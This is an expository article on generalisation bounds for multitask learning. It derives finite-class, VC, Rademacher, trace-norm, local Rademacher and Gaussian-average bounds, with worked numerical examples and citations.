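# Generalisation bounds for multitask learning: how they are derived, what they assume and where they fail

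## What a multitask generalisation bound says

Multitask learning trains predictors for several related problems together, so that the data for each can help with the others. Face recognition in private photo collections is a typical case. Each person has different friends to recognise, and few people supply enough photographs to train an accurate classifier from their own data alone, but the features that distinguish faces are much the same for everybody. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari et al., 2023) describes a common design in which one neural network extracts facial features for all users and a separate final layer for each user maps those features to names.

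A predictor that does well on its training data may do badly on new data. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits the difference. It has the form

error on new data ≤ training error + a term for complexity and confidence,

and it holds with high probability over the random draw of the training data. The last term grows with the number or richness of the candidate predictors and shrinks with the number of examples. In the multitask case both errors are usually averages over the tasks, and the main question is how much of the complexity term the tasks can share. Zhang and Yang (2017), in *A Survey on Multi-Task Learning*, trace the first multitask bound to Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011), which originally appeared in 2000.

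### Tasks, losses and risks

In this theory, a task is a probability distribution over input-label pairs. In Baxter's example, the task is to recognise pictures of a person called Mary. The inputs are images, the label is 1 for Mary and 0 for anyone else, and the distribution concentrates on pictures of faces with their correct labels. The learner has no access to the distribution itself, only to a training sample of n pairs drawn independently from it.

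A loss function assigns each prediction a penalty, here between 0 and 1. Classification usually uses the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The upper limit matters for the proofs because, without it, a very rare input with a very large loss could account for most of the long-run average and still be missing from almost every sample of realistic size.

The training error of a predictor is its average loss on the n training pairs. Its risk is its expected loss on a new pair from the same distribution, which under the zero-one loss is simply the probability of a mistake. The gap, below, means the risk minus the training error. With T tasks and n examples of each, the task-averaged risk of the predictors g₁, …, g_T is

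(1/T) × [risk of g₁ on task 1 + … + risk of g_T on task T],

and the average training error is the same expression with training errors in place of risks.

A low risk may be impossible because no candidate suits the tasks. Theorists therefore also study the excess risk, which is the risk of the learned predictors minus the lowest risk that the chosen classes allow. A problem is realisable if some candidate makes no errors, so that this lowest risk is zero. Agnostic results do not assume that the problem is realisable.

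### The bound for a single task

For a predictor fixed before anyone looks at the data, the training error is an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1, and the risk is their common mean. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the risk exceeds the training error by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ, the acceptable probability of failure, and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk exceeds the training error by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For n = 500 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.055.

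A learning algorithm, however, picks its predictor after the data have come in, and it picks one with a low training error. Among many candidates some will look good by luck. The usual remedy is uniform convergence: a guarantee that training error and risk are close for every candidate at once, and therefore for whichever one the algorithm picks. If there are N candidates, the probability that the guarantee fails for at least one of them is at most N times the probability for a single one. This step is the union bound, and it leads to

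gap ≤ √( [ln N + ln(1/δ)] / (2n) ).

*Bounds for Linear Multi-Task Learning* (Maurer, 2006) starts from this inequality. With N = 2¹⁰ candidates (about a thousand) and the same n and δ, the gap is at most 0.10. This is less than twice the bound for a single candidate, because the bound depends on N only through its logarithm.

Most classes used in practice have real-valued parameters and so contain infinitely many predictors, which makes ln N useless. For binary classifiers, the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, replaces it. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of giving each point one of two labels, some classifier in the class produces exactly that labelling. The VC dimension v is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane shatter any three points that do not lie on one line but no set of four, so v = 3. For half-spaces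 in d dimensions, v = d + 1. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) restates the basic theorem that a class of binary classifiers is learnable over all distributions if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

The theorem rests on counting. On a finite set of n points even an infinite class produces only finitely many labellings, and once n exceeds v their number is at most (en/v)ᵛ, which for large n is far smaller than 2ⁿ. A proof can therefore apply the union bound to labellings instead of classifiers. It does so on 2n points, because it compares the training sample with a second, hypothetical sample of the same size. Baxter gives the result in this form: with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

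risk ≤ training error + √( (32/n) × [v ln(2en/v) + ln(4/δ)] ).

The constants are loose. For half-spaces in ten dimensions, where v = 11, the square root is about 2.0 with n = 500 and δ = 0.05. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it holds but rules out no error rate. The square root falls below 1 only when n reaches about 2,700.

According to Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, the early agnostic bounds carried an extra logarithmic factor, which Talagrand's methods removed in 1994. An algorithm that minimises training error reaches an excess risk of ε with on the order of (v + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, and in general no algorithm can improve on that order. Solving for ε gives an unspecified constant times √((v + ln(1/δ))/n), where the square root is 0.17 in the example. The newer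 result therefore gives the correct rate but no numerical bound to replace the older one, which is of no use at this sample size.

Such a guarantee can also be proved without uniform convergence. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) proves one of the same order for classifiers that may leave some inputs undefined, a setting in which minimising the training error can fail. The multitask bounds of Baxter and Maurer do use uniform convergence, which also bounds the excess risk of the learned predictor, the candidate with the lowest training error. Its risk is no higher than its training error plus the uniform gap, and its training error is no higher than that of the candidate with the lowest risk. The lowest-risk candidate does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality alone keeps its training error close to its risk. The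 excess risk of the learned predictor is therefore at most slightly larger than the uniform gap.

The bound does not limit the lowest risk itself. Baxter states that the theorem makes the gap small, and that the size of the error depends on the choice of class. If the class contains no good predictor, adding data will not produce one.

### One representation and many predictors

Much of multitask theory concerns predictors with two parts. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, write the predictor for task t as fₜ(h(x)). The representation h, which all tasks share, maps an input to K features, and the task-specific predictor fₜ maps those features to an answer for task t. In the photo example, h is the network that extracts facial features, and fₜ is the final layer for one user. The learner chooses h from a class H and f₁, …, f_T from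 a class F to minimise the average training error over all nT examples.

Baxter describes the same setup in terms of hypothesis spaces. Each h determines a hypothesis space, the set of all predictors f(h(x)) with f in F, so choosing h means choosing one hypothesis space for all tasks from a family of them. Maurer notes that the two descriptions are equivalent and prefers to speak of functions, which is easier to follow when H and F are given.

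This kind of training can serve two goals. One is to do well on the T training tasks, in which case the learner keeps h and all the fₜ, and the task-averaged risk is the natural measure of success. The other, which Aliakbarpour and colleagues call metalearning, is to prepare for future tasks. The learner then keeps only h and trains a new task-specific predictor for each new task. In the photo example, this means building features for people who have not yet joined the service. A guarantee for future tasks requires some link between them and the old ones, usually the assumption that both come from one environment, a probability distribution over tasks. It also requires enough training tasks, whereas the first goal makes sense for any fixed number.

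About the first goal Baxter remarks that it is really ordinary learning with a richer hypothesis space. Taken literally, the remark supplies a proof.

### The simplest multitask bound

Suppose that H and F are finite, with |H| and |F| members. We can treat the list (h, f₁, …, f_T) as a single candidate, whose average training error is the mean of nT independent losses. Hoeffding's inequality allows the distributions of these losses to differ across tasks. For one fixed list, the probability that the task-averaged risk exceeds the average training error by ε or more is therefore at most exp(−2nTε²).

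The next step is to count the lists. There are |H| ways to choose the representation and |F| ways to choose the predictor for each of the T tasks, which makes |H| × |F|ᵀ lists in all. By the union bound, the probability of failure for at least one list is at most |H| × |F|ᵀ × exp(−2nTε²). Setting this equal to δ and taking logarithms gives

2nTε² = ln|H| + T ln|F| + ln(1/δ).

Dividing by 2nT and taking the square root yields the multitask bound near the start of Maurer's paper. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all lists at once,

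average gap ≤ √( [ ln|F| + (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / T ] / (2n) ).

The bound divides the complexity of the representation by the number of tasks, but not the complexity of the task-specific predictors. The learner uses the data from all the tasks to choose a single representation. Each additional task brings n more examples but also another predictor to choose, so adding tasks doesn't reduce the predictors' contribution to the bound.

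As an example, the table shows the two terms inside the square brackets and the resulting bound for 2¹⁰ task-specific predictors, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ representations, n = 500 and δ = 0.05. With these values, ln|F| is 6.9, ln|H| is 693.1 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0.

| Tasks | Task-specific term | Representation and confidence, divided by T | Average gap at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 696.1 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 69.6 | 0.28 |
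| 100 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 0.12 |
| limit of many tasks | 6.9 | 0 | 0.08 |

With one task the bound is almost useless, because it allows a risk of 0.84, worse than tossing a coin, even when the training error is zero. If the training error is above 0.16, the bound exceeds 1 and is vacuous. At 100 tasks the two terms are about equal. Adding more tasks then helps little, because the remaining 0.08 comes from the task-specific predictors and can be reduced only by using more examples per task or a smaller class F. Four times as many examples per task would halve it. Requiring higher confidence barely changes the bound. With ten tasks, it stays at 0.28 when δ is lowered from 0.05 to one in a million.

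It takes 1,000 bits to single out a representation and 10 bits to single out a predictor, so the learner has to determine 1,000 + 10T bits from 500T examples. That is 1,010 bits from 500 examples for one task, and 2,000 bits from 50,000 examples for a hundred tasks. Aliakbarpour and colleagues obtain the same count in VC theory. They treat the whole list as one classifier that receives the task's number along with the input, and for finite classes they bound the VC dimension of these joint classifiers by log₂|H| + T log₂|F|.

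If every task chose its own representation, the number of lists would be (|H| × |F|)ᵀ, T would divide only ln(1/δ), and the bound would stay at 0.84 for a hundred tasks. If the learner knew the right representation in advance, ln|H| would drop out and the bound would be 0.10 for a single task. Maurer points out that a well-chosen representation improves the single-task bound only if it is chosen before the data are seen; choosing it from the same data brings back the whole penalty. Joint training moves from the first of these extremes towards the second as T grows. Wang, Zhang and Vinayak (2025), in *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure*, use the same two extremes as benchmarks and describe the penalty as amortised over the tasks.

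The same pattern holds in much more complicated settings. *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026) gives a bound for neural networks that predict how dynamical systems evolve. Sharing the networks across T tasks divides the dominant complexity term by √T, while the term for each task-specific part shrinks only as 1/√n.

The guarantee covers only the average across tasks, so Maurer calls it a little weaker than the usual single-task guarantee. A bound of 0.12 on the average gap over a hundred tasks would still hold if the predictors for eleven tasks fit the training data perfectly and got every new example wrong, as long as the gap on the other 89 was zero.

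The derivation does not require the tasks to have anything in common. One could pool face recognition with the prediction of share prices, and the bound on the gap would still shrink as T grows. The mismatch would raise the training error, because no single representation would serve both kinds of task well. Maurer therefore offers a small average training error as an operational definition of relatedness, relative to the classes H and F. The complexity term is the same whether the training error is small or large. With the hundred tasks of the example, a training error of 0.02 gives a risk of at most 0.14, and a training error of 0.40 gives a risk of at most 0.52.

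### Questions to put to a bound

Published bounds are more elaborate than this one, and they differ in which risk is on the left-hand side. It may be the task-averaged risk, the excess risk, the risk on each task separately or the expected risk on a future task. A bound on one does not automatically carry over to another, so it is worth checking which risk a bound covers before relying on it. Wang and colleagues, for instance, study tasks that arrive one after another and require a small excess risk on every task, which a small average excess risk would not ensure.

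In a sense, the finite-class bound covers any network on a computer, because W weights of 32 bits each allow at most 2³²ᵂ different representations. But for a million weights, ln|H| is about 22 million, and the representation term alone keeps the bound above 1 until there are about 11 million examples across all tasks. Bounds for infinite classes replace the count of representations with finer measures of size, but they restrict the permitted classes. Baxter's result for neural networks requires bounded weights, and Maurer and colleagues limit how sharply a task-specific predictor's output can change as the features change.

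The derivation above assumed that examples are independent both within a task and between tasks. Independence between tasks fails if the same photographs serve several tasks, with a different label for each. The nT losses then form only n independent groups, and Hoeffding's inequality gives exp(−2nε²) instead of exp(−2nTε²), so this proof no longer shows any reduction in the number of examples needed per task. Baxter also assumes equal sample sizes, mainly to simplify the analysis. Other results restrict the distributions. Wang and colleagues, for example, assume that all tasks have the same distribution of inputs and that one representation in the class suits them all.

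Finally, a numerical guarantee requires known constants. The finite-class bound and the VC bound, with its factor of 32, both have them. The main multitask theorem of Maurer and colleagues contains two universal constants whose values are not given in its statement. Readers can use such a theorem to work out how the bound changes when the number of tasks doubles, but not whether the bound is below 1.

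## Deriving a bound with Rademacher averages for linear predictors

The finite-class bound depends on the number of candidates, so it does not apply to a class of linear predictors, which is infinite. The VC dimension of such a class is finite but grows with the input dimension, so a bound based on it is too loose to be useful with 100 examples per task and images of 10,000 pixels. Rademacher averages measure a class by its behaviour on the inputs that the learner observes. For linear predictors whose weight vectors have bounded norm, these averages do not grow with the dimension. Maurer credits Ando and Zhang (2005) with the first use of Rademacher averages in multitask learning.

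### From random signs to a bound on risk

Consider a class of lists of functions (g₁, …, g_T), one function per task, and write xₜᵢ for example i of task t. Toss a fair coin for every example to get a sign σₜᵢ, which is +1 or −1. The Rademacher average of the class on this sample is

R̂ = mean over the signs of the largest value of (1/(nT)) × Σₜ Σᵢ σₜᵢ gₜ(xₜᵢ),

where the largest value is over all lists in the class. The signs are pure noise, so R̂ measures how well the class can fit noise. If the class contains a single list, the positive and negative signs cancel on average and R̂ is 0. If the functions take the values 0 and 1 and the class can produce every pattern of them, some list picks up exactly the positive signs, about half of the total, and R̂ is 1/2. Some papers, including Maurer's of 2006, put an extra factor of 2 into the definition. The figures below leave it out.

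The appendix to Maurer's paper proves the connection between R̂ and risk. Let gₜ(xₜᵢ) now stand for the loss of task t's predictor on example i, which lies between 0 and 1. Let Ψ be the largest gap, over all lists, between task-averaged risk and average training error. Ψ depends on the training sample, and the aim is to show that it is probably small.

The argument begins with an imaginary second sample of the same shape, drawn afresh from the same T tasks. The risk of a list is its expected average loss on this second sample. A maximum of means never exceeds the mean of the maximum, so the mean of Ψ is at most the mean of the largest difference between average loss on the second sample and average loss on the first.

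The next step is symmetrisation. Swapping a training example with its counterpart in the second sample reverses the sign of their contribution to the difference, but leaves the mean unchanged because the two have the same distribution. We can therefore multiply each contribution by either sign without changing the mean, and we can pick the signs by coin toss. The signed difference then splits into one part for each sample, and each part contributes at most R, the expected value of R̂ over training samples. So the mean of Ψ is at most 2R.

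A bounded-difference inequality, due to McDiarmid, leads from the mean to the sample at hand. Replacing one of the nT examples moves the average training error of any list by at most 1/(nT), and so it moves Ψ by no more than that. For a function of independent examples with this property, the probability of exceeding its mean by s or more is at most exp(−2nTs²), the same expression as in Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all lists at once,

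task-averaged risk ≤ average training error + 2R + √( ln(1/δ) / (2nT) ).

R still depends on the unknown distributions. Since R̂ also changes by at most 1/(nT) when one example changes, we can apply the inequality again to replace R with R̂. The last term then grows to √(9 ln(2/δ)/(2nT)), which is only about 0.013 for n = 100, T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, so the bound now depends almost entirely on R̂.

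Like the finite-class bound, this bound requires all nT examples to be independent, but the tasks need not have anything in common, because each swap takes place within one task.

If the loss is L-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L times the change in the prediction, then the Rademacher average of the losses is at most L times that of the predictions. This bound removes the labels from the calculation, so it is enough to study how well the predictors fit random signs on the inputs.

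### Why the input dimension drops out

Suppose each task t has its own weight vector vₜ, of length at most B, and the prediction for an input x is the inner product ⟨vₜ, x⟩. The signed sum for task t is then the inner product of vₜ with zₜ = Σᵢ σₜᵢ xₜᵢ. This is largest when vₜ has length B and points in the direction of zₜ, and its maximum is B times the length of zₜ.

The vector zₜ is the end of a random walk with n steps, each step being an input or its negative. For inputs of length 1, the mean squared distance from the start is exactly n, since the cross terms between different steps average to zero. This holds in three dimensions and in three million. The mean length of zₜ is thus at most √n, and dividing by n gives

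R̂ ≤ B/√n for separate learning.

The estimate depends on the maximum lengths of the inputs and weight vectors, not on their dimension. It does not depend on the number of tasks either, because additional tasks do not help when the weight vectors are unconnected. Maurer and Pontil (2018), in *Bounds for Vector-Valued Function Estimation*, also prove a lower bound of B/√(2n), so the estimate, which is the benchmark for joint learning, is at most about 41 per cent too high.

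### Maurer's bound for a shared preprocessor

Maurer connects the tasks through a shared linear map A, which is applied to the input before the task-specific weights. Task t predicts the sign of ⟨Ax, vₜ⟩. The zero-one loss jumps between 0 and 1 when the prediction changes sign, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant L. The usual remedy is to substitute a loss based on the margin, which is ⟨Ax, vₜ⟩ multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1, and is positive when the classifier is right. The substitute loss equals 1 for margins of zero or less and falls linearly to 0 at a margin of γ. It is never smaller than the zero-one loss, and its L is 1/γ. Its average over the training data is the margin error, which penalises correct predictions with margins below γ as well as mistakes.

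The theorem holds for inputs of length at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all weight vectors of length at most 1, all bounded symmetric maps A with ‖A‖ ≥ 1 and all γ between 0 and 1,

average error ≤ margin error + (8‖A‖/(γ√n)) × √(‖C‖ + 1/T) + √( ln(4‖A‖/(δγ)) / (2nT) ).

Both norms are Hilbert-Schmidt norms, which are the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If A projects the inputs onto a K-dimensional subspace, it has K eigenvalues equal to 1 and its norm is √K, so ‖A‖ measures the size of the representation. C is the covariance of the inputs pooled across all tasks, computed without subtracting their mean. For any direction, it gives the mean squared component of an input in that direction. Its eigenvalues add up to the mean squared length of the inputs, which is at most 1. If unit-length inputs are spread evenly over d dimensions, C has d eigenvalues equal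 to 1/d, so ‖C‖ is 1/√d.

So a higher dimension makes this bound smaller. The reason is in the proof, which has to limit the sum of ⟨Azₜ, vₜ⟩ over the tasks, where zₜ is the random walk of task t. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds this sum by ‖A‖ times the square root of the sum of |⟨zₜ, zᵣ⟩| over all pairs of tasks t and r. Pairing each task with itself produces the 1/T in the theorem. Pairs of different tasks produce ‖C‖, which reflects how far their random walks overlap. In a space of many dimensions, two independent walks are nearly perpendicular, so a map of modest norm that amplifies the noise of one task barely amplifies the noise of another. In two dimensions the walks overlap heavily, and one map can amplify the noise of all the tasks. The earlier bound of Ando and Zhang, by contrast, increases linearly with the dimension.

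With K = 5, n = 100, T = 1,000 and d = 1,000, the middle term is 0.32/γ. The matching term for separate learning is 2/(γ√n), or 0.2/γ, so the theorem in this form shows no benefit from multitask learning. The factor of 8 arises partly because the theorem allows every A. If we restrict A in advance to projections onto five dimensions, Maurer's more general result brings the factor arbitrarily close to 2, with a logarithmic increase in the last term. The middle term then falls to 0.081/γ, about 2.5 times smaller than the term for separate learning. Its size still depends on γ, and at a margin of 0.1 it is 0.81.

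‖C‖ depends on the unknown distribution, but a companion theorem replaces it with a quantity that the learner can compute from the inner products between all pairs of training inputs. This replacement makes the constant in the last term larger.

### The trace-norm bound

A K-dimensional projection requires choosing K, but trace-norm regularisation does not. It limits the trace norm of the matrix V whose rows are the weight vectors v₁, …, v_T. The trace norm is the sum of the singular values, and limiting it favours matrices whose rows lie near a low-dimensional subspace. Maurer and Pontil (2012), in *Excess risk bounds for multitask learning with trace norm regularization*, study the class of all V with trace norm at most B√T.

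The factor √T keeps the class from shrinking as the number of tasks T grows. In a later paper, Maurer and Pontil describe a class without such a factor as "regularized to death as T increases". If all tasks share one weight vector v, the trace norm is √T times the length of v, so a constant limit on the trace norm would force v towards zero as T grows.

Their theorem assumes inputs of length at most 1 and an L-Lipschitz loss between 0 and 1. If the learner picks the V with the lowest average training error, then with probability at least 1 − δ

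excess risk ≤ 2LB × [ √(λ/n) + √( 2(ln(nT) + 1)/(nT) ) ] + √( 8 ln(3/δ)/(nT) ),

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance of the pooled training inputs. The trace of the covariance is hidden in the assumption about length. In the general version of Maurer and Pontil (2018), the second expression in the brackets is √(2τ(ln(nT) + 1)/(nT)), where τ is the largest trace of any single task's covariance, that is, its mean squared input length. For unit-length inputs τ is 1.

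The trace term therefore depends on the variation of the inputs across all directions. It comes from having to learn what the tasks share, and it vanishes as the number of tasks T grows. The eigenvalue term √(λ/n) depends only on the variation in the direction where the inputs vary most. It does not shrink as T grows, because each task must still be fitted to its own n examples.

Both terms come from the random walks. Let Z be the matrix formed from z₁, …, z_T. By a duality between matrix norms, the largest signed sum that any V in the class can achieve is exactly B√T times the largest singular value of Z. Mohammadigohari (2026), in *Trace-Norm Geometry of Composed Multitask Predictors*, states this as an exact formula for the Rademacher average, so the bound is loose only in its estimate of that singular value. The square of the singular value is the sum of the T walks' squared displacements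 along the direction that maximises this sum. If the squared displacements equalled their averages, the sum would be nTλ. The signed sum would then be B√T · √(nTλ), and dividing it by nT gives B√(λ/n). The trace term accounts for random deviations from these averages.

If we use a cruder estimate, replacing the largest singular value with the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values, we get B/√n, the same as for separate learning. Mohammadigohari shows that for mutually perpendicular inputs the exact value is smaller than this by a factor of √T.

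### Five shared features in 5 to 1,000 dimensions

Suppose that the inputs have length 1 and are spread evenly over d dimensions, so that λ = 1/d. There are 1,000 tasks with 100 examples each, and the weight vectors have length at most B and lie in a common five-dimensional subspace. The matrix V of these weight vectors has at most K = 5 nonzero singular values, and their sum can reach √K × B√T. The trace-norm class needs radius √5 × B to contain every such V, so we replace B with √5 × B in the formula.

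The trace term is then 0.035B in every dimension, and the eigenvalue term is B√(K/(dn)). The table gives the resulting bounds on the Rademacher average, with B = √d in the last two columns.

| Dimension d | Eigenvalue term | Joint learning, both terms | Separate learning | Joint, if B = √d | Separate, if B = √d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.100B | 0.135B | 0.1B | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.050B | 0.085B | 0.1B | 0.38 | 0.45 |
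| 100 | 0.022B | 0.058B | 0.1B | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.007B | 0.042B | 0.1B | 1.34 | 3.16 |

At d = 1,000, the bound for joint learning is less than half the bound for separate learning. The Rademacher average for separate learning is at least 0.071B, so a loose bound for separate learning does not explain this difference. The joint bound is below 0.1B from d = 12 onwards and below 0.071B from d = 41 onwards.

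At d = 5 the eigenvalue term alone is 0.1B, as large as the entire bound for separate learning. A five-dimensional subspace is then the whole space, so there is no shared structure to discover, and the trace term only makes the bound larger. In general, the ratio of the eigenvalue term to the separate-learning bound is √(K/d). Maurer and Pontil interpret K/d as the share of the available information that the tasks use. If the data lie on a single line, λ equals the mean squared length and the trace-norm bound is always worse than the standard single-task bound.

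The relevant d is an effective dimension, the trace of the covariance divided by its largest eigenvalue, and it can be far below the number of input coordinates. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2014), in *An Inequality with Applications to Structured Sparsity and Multitask Dictionary Learning*, measured it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. With raw pixels, the largest eigenvalue was about 0.95 of the trace, so the effective dimension was barely more than 1. After they subtracted the average image, the ratio was below 0.1. For five shared features, the eigenvalue term would be more than twice the separate bound on the raw data and at most 0.71 of it on the centred data, so the advantage can depend on whether the data are centred.

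B has a different meaning in each row, so the column for joint learning does not show that high-dimensional problems are easier. A unit-length input spread over d dimensions has a component of about 1/√d along any fixed direction, so a weight vector of length 1 produces predictions of about 0.03 when d = 1,000. To produce predictions of about 1, the weight vector must have length √d. Maurer and colleagues make the same point in terms of margins, which have to shrink like 1/√d.

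With B = √d, the eigenvalue term is √(K/n), or 0.22, in every dimension, but the trace term rises from 0.08 at d = 5 to 1.12 at d = 1,000. Reducing the trace term to 0.22 at d = 1,000 would take about 32,000 tasks. The bound on excess risk is at least 2L times the figures in the table, so it is vacuous at d = 1,000 for L = 1. The theorem shows that learning in high dimensions takes far less data with sharing than with separate learning, but not that 100 examples for each of 1,000 tasks are enough.

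The constants also affect whether the bound is lower for joint learning than for separate learning. With n, T and K as above and d = 1,000, the version of the 2012 theorem stated above gives a leading contribution of 0.085LB to the excess risk, against 0.2LB for separate learning. Maurer and Pontil give a second version, which uses the true covariance instead of the sample covariance. It has a factor of 5 in place of √2 and gives 0.26LB, which is more than the figure for separate learning.

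Other routes to a bound for five-dimensional subspaces also give different figures. Maurer's 2006 paper includes a variant for large numbers of tasks, which in the present convention gives about 0.038B, slightly less than the trace-norm bound. As T grows without limit, though, it only falls to 0.027B, while the trace-norm bound falls to 0.007B. The 2014 paper uses a lemma about unions: the Rademacher average of M classes together is at most the largest of their separate averages plus a term proportional to √(ln M). Applied to a fine grid of task weights, the lemma gives

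R̂ ≤ B × [ √(K/(nT)) + 4√( Kλ ln(16d/K)/n ) ].

The part that depends on T no longer contains a logarithm, so this bound approaches its limit faster as T grows, but the limit is higher. In the example it comes to 0.087B, just below the bound for separate learning.

All these results require a value of B that does not depend on the sample. In practice, a learner more often adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to a weight μ times the norm. Mohammadigohari points out that this penalty also bounds the norm. The penalised loss of the chosen V cannot exceed that of V = 0, so the norm of V is at most the training loss of the zero predictor divided by μ. For the logistic loss that is ln 2/μ, whatever the data, and the theorem applies with this bound as long as μ was fixed before the sample was seen.

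### Faster rates when errors are small

The bounds so far shrink as 1/√n even when some predictor in the class makes no errors, which is too pessimistic. The average of 100 zero-one losses has a standard deviation of 0.05 if the error rate is one half, but only about 0.01 if the error rate is 1 per cent. A Rademacher average over the whole class includes the bad predictors, whose training errors fluctuate most and which the learner would never choose.

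A local Rademacher average takes the maximum only over candidates whose variance is at most some number r. For a loss between 0 and 1, a small risk implies a small variance, so a bound on the risk can serve as a new, smaller r. Suppose the local average is √(r/n) with n = 100. Starting from r = 1, repeated substitution gives 0.1, 0.032, 0.018 and so on, settling at 0.01, which is 1/n. The proofs use this fixed point r\* directly, defining it as the solution of r = ψ(r), where ψ(r) is an upper bound on the local average. They require ψ to be sub-root, meaning that it is non-negative and never decreases, while ψ(r)/√r never increases. This guarantees a single positive solution.

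The rate depends on the class. For linear predictors with bounded norm, if the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix fall like 1/j^α with α > 1, a standard calculation gives a fixed point of order n^(−α/(1+α)). At α = 2 this is n^(−2/3), which is faster than 1/√n but slower than 1/n.

Yousefi, Lei and colleagues (2016), in *Local Rademacher Complexity-based Learning Guarantees for Multi-Task Learning*, extended the method to multitask problems, including trace-norm and graph-based regularisation. McDiarmid's inequality is inadequate here because it uses only the range of the losses, so they proved a multitask version of Talagrand's inequality, which also uses the variance. Their theorem covers very general classes of predictor lists under a Bernstein condition, which requires the variance of a candidate's excess loss to be at most a constant times its mean. Faster rates do not eliminate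 the error from fitting individual tasks. For graph-based regularisation, both their bound and the earlier bound they compare it with have nonzero limits as T grows.

Watkins, Ullah and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Rates for Multi-Task Representation Learning*, consider the narrower design in which all tasks share a representation and each one picks its own predictor freely from the same class. This structure allows them to reuse a single-task concentration inequality with its original constants. Their basic inequality has a free parameter a > 1. For losses between 0 and 1, and without its numerical constants and confidence terms, it is

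risk ≤ (a/(a − 1)) × training error + a × r\*.

Setting a near 1 keeps the second term small but inflates the training error, and a large a does the reverse. Let e be the lowest average risk that the class allows. Balancing the terms gives an excess risk of order √(e × r\*) + r\*. If r\* is 0.01, this expression is 0.06 for e = 0.25 and 0.01 for e = 0. Such a rate is called optimistic because it is fast when the tasks are nearly realisable and otherwise matches the ordinary rate, without requiring knowledge of which case applies.

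The fast rate requires a loss that is non-negative, bounded and smooth, meaning that its slope changes only gradually, as with the squared loss on a bounded range. Watkins and colleagues note that a Lipschitz loss is generally not enough, even in the realisable case. They also assume that the task-specific predictors are Lipschitz, that all predictions stay within a fixed range, and that every task has the same input distribution and depends on the inputs through one common representation.

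For linear representations, linear task-specific predictors and the squared loss, they obtain r\* of order K²d/(nT) + K/n. With the numbers of the worked example and d = 1,000, this is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. The bound depends on the input dimension d again because the input coordinates have a fixed typical size, which gives each input a length of about √d. Setting B = √d in the trace-norm bound also introduces d. The squares of its two terms are then K/n and Kd/(nT) times a logarithmic factor, which differs from r\* only by that factor and one power of K. When e is near zero, locality lets the excess risk approach the sum itself, 0.30, whereas the global bound has its square root, 0.55.

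But the linear example omits logarithmic factors, which are large. The general theorem multiplies the complexity terms by a constant of unspecified size and by the fourth power of ln(nT), which is about 17,600 for 100,000 examples. Unless the constant is tiny, the bound is vacuous at this sample size, even for tasks that the class can solve perfectly.

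## Deriving a bound with Gaussian averages for nonlinear representations

The bounds for linear predictors rely on a convenience that neural networks lack. Because ⟨v, x⟩ is linear in x, the signed sum over a task's examples collapses into one inner product between the weight vector v and the end of a random walk. With a nonlinear representation h, a proof has to limit the largest value of

Σₜ Σᵢ σₜᵢ fₜ(h(xₜᵢ))

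over all h in H and all f₁, …, f_T in F, and the signs cannot move inside h. In *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, Maurer and colleagues therefore peel off the task-specific predictors first and then measure the class H by itself. To do so they replace the random signs with normal variables.

### Why ordinary contraction is not enough

Contraction removes an L-Lipschitz loss from a Rademacher average and multiplies the bound by L. It cannot remove the task-specific predictors in the same way.

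One difficulty is that the learner chooses the predictors after seeing the data. Suppose a class contains two functions, one that leaves a nonzero vector y unchanged and one that turns it into −y. Both have Lipschitz constant 1. The Rademacher average of a single vector is zero. But the two functions produce the pair {y, −y}, and at least one member of the pair always has a signed sum of zero or more, so the average becomes positive. Multiplying the original average by the Lipschitz constant would wrongly give zero. Maurer (2014), in *A chain rule for the expected suprema of Gaussian processes*, notes that a union bound solves the problem if the class of functions is small. For very large classes, one can use covering numbers, which count how many functions it takes to approximate every function in the class, but the method then loses its simplicity.

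The other reason is that fₜ combines K features into one number, whereas the usual Rademacher contraction handles functions of one real variable. The contraction does not extend to all maps that are Lipschitz in Euclidean distance, and it can fail even for a rotation, which preserves distances. For example, consider the N coordinate vectors of length 1 and their negatives. If the entries of each vector are added with random signs, each sum is +1 or −1, and the largest is always 1. After a rotation that gives every entry of each vector the same size, 1/√N, each sum has N small random terms and behaves like a standard normal variable. The largest sum then grows roughly like √(2 ln N), and for N = 65,536 it is typically more than 4.

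### Gaussian averages and Slepian's lemma

Let γ be a vector of independent standard normal variables. The Gaussian average of a set Y of vectors is

G(Y) = mean over γ of the largest value of ⟨γ, y⟩,

where the largest value is over all y in Y. Unlike R̂, it is not divided by the number of examples. A rotation leaves G(Y) unchanged, because γ has the same distribution in every direction. In fact, the distances between the vectors determine G(Y) completely, since ⟨γ, y⟩ − ⟨γ, y′⟩ is normal with variance ‖y − y′‖².

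Normal variables can replace the random signs because a Rademacher average is at most √(π/2), or about 1.25, times the corresponding Gaussian average. This holds because a normal variable is a random sign times an absolute value whose mean is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and replacing the absolute values with their mean cannot raise the expected maximum. The Gaussian average can be larger than the Rademacher average by a logarithmic factor. For example, the unrotated coordinate vectors have a Rademacher average of 1 but a Gaussian average above 4.

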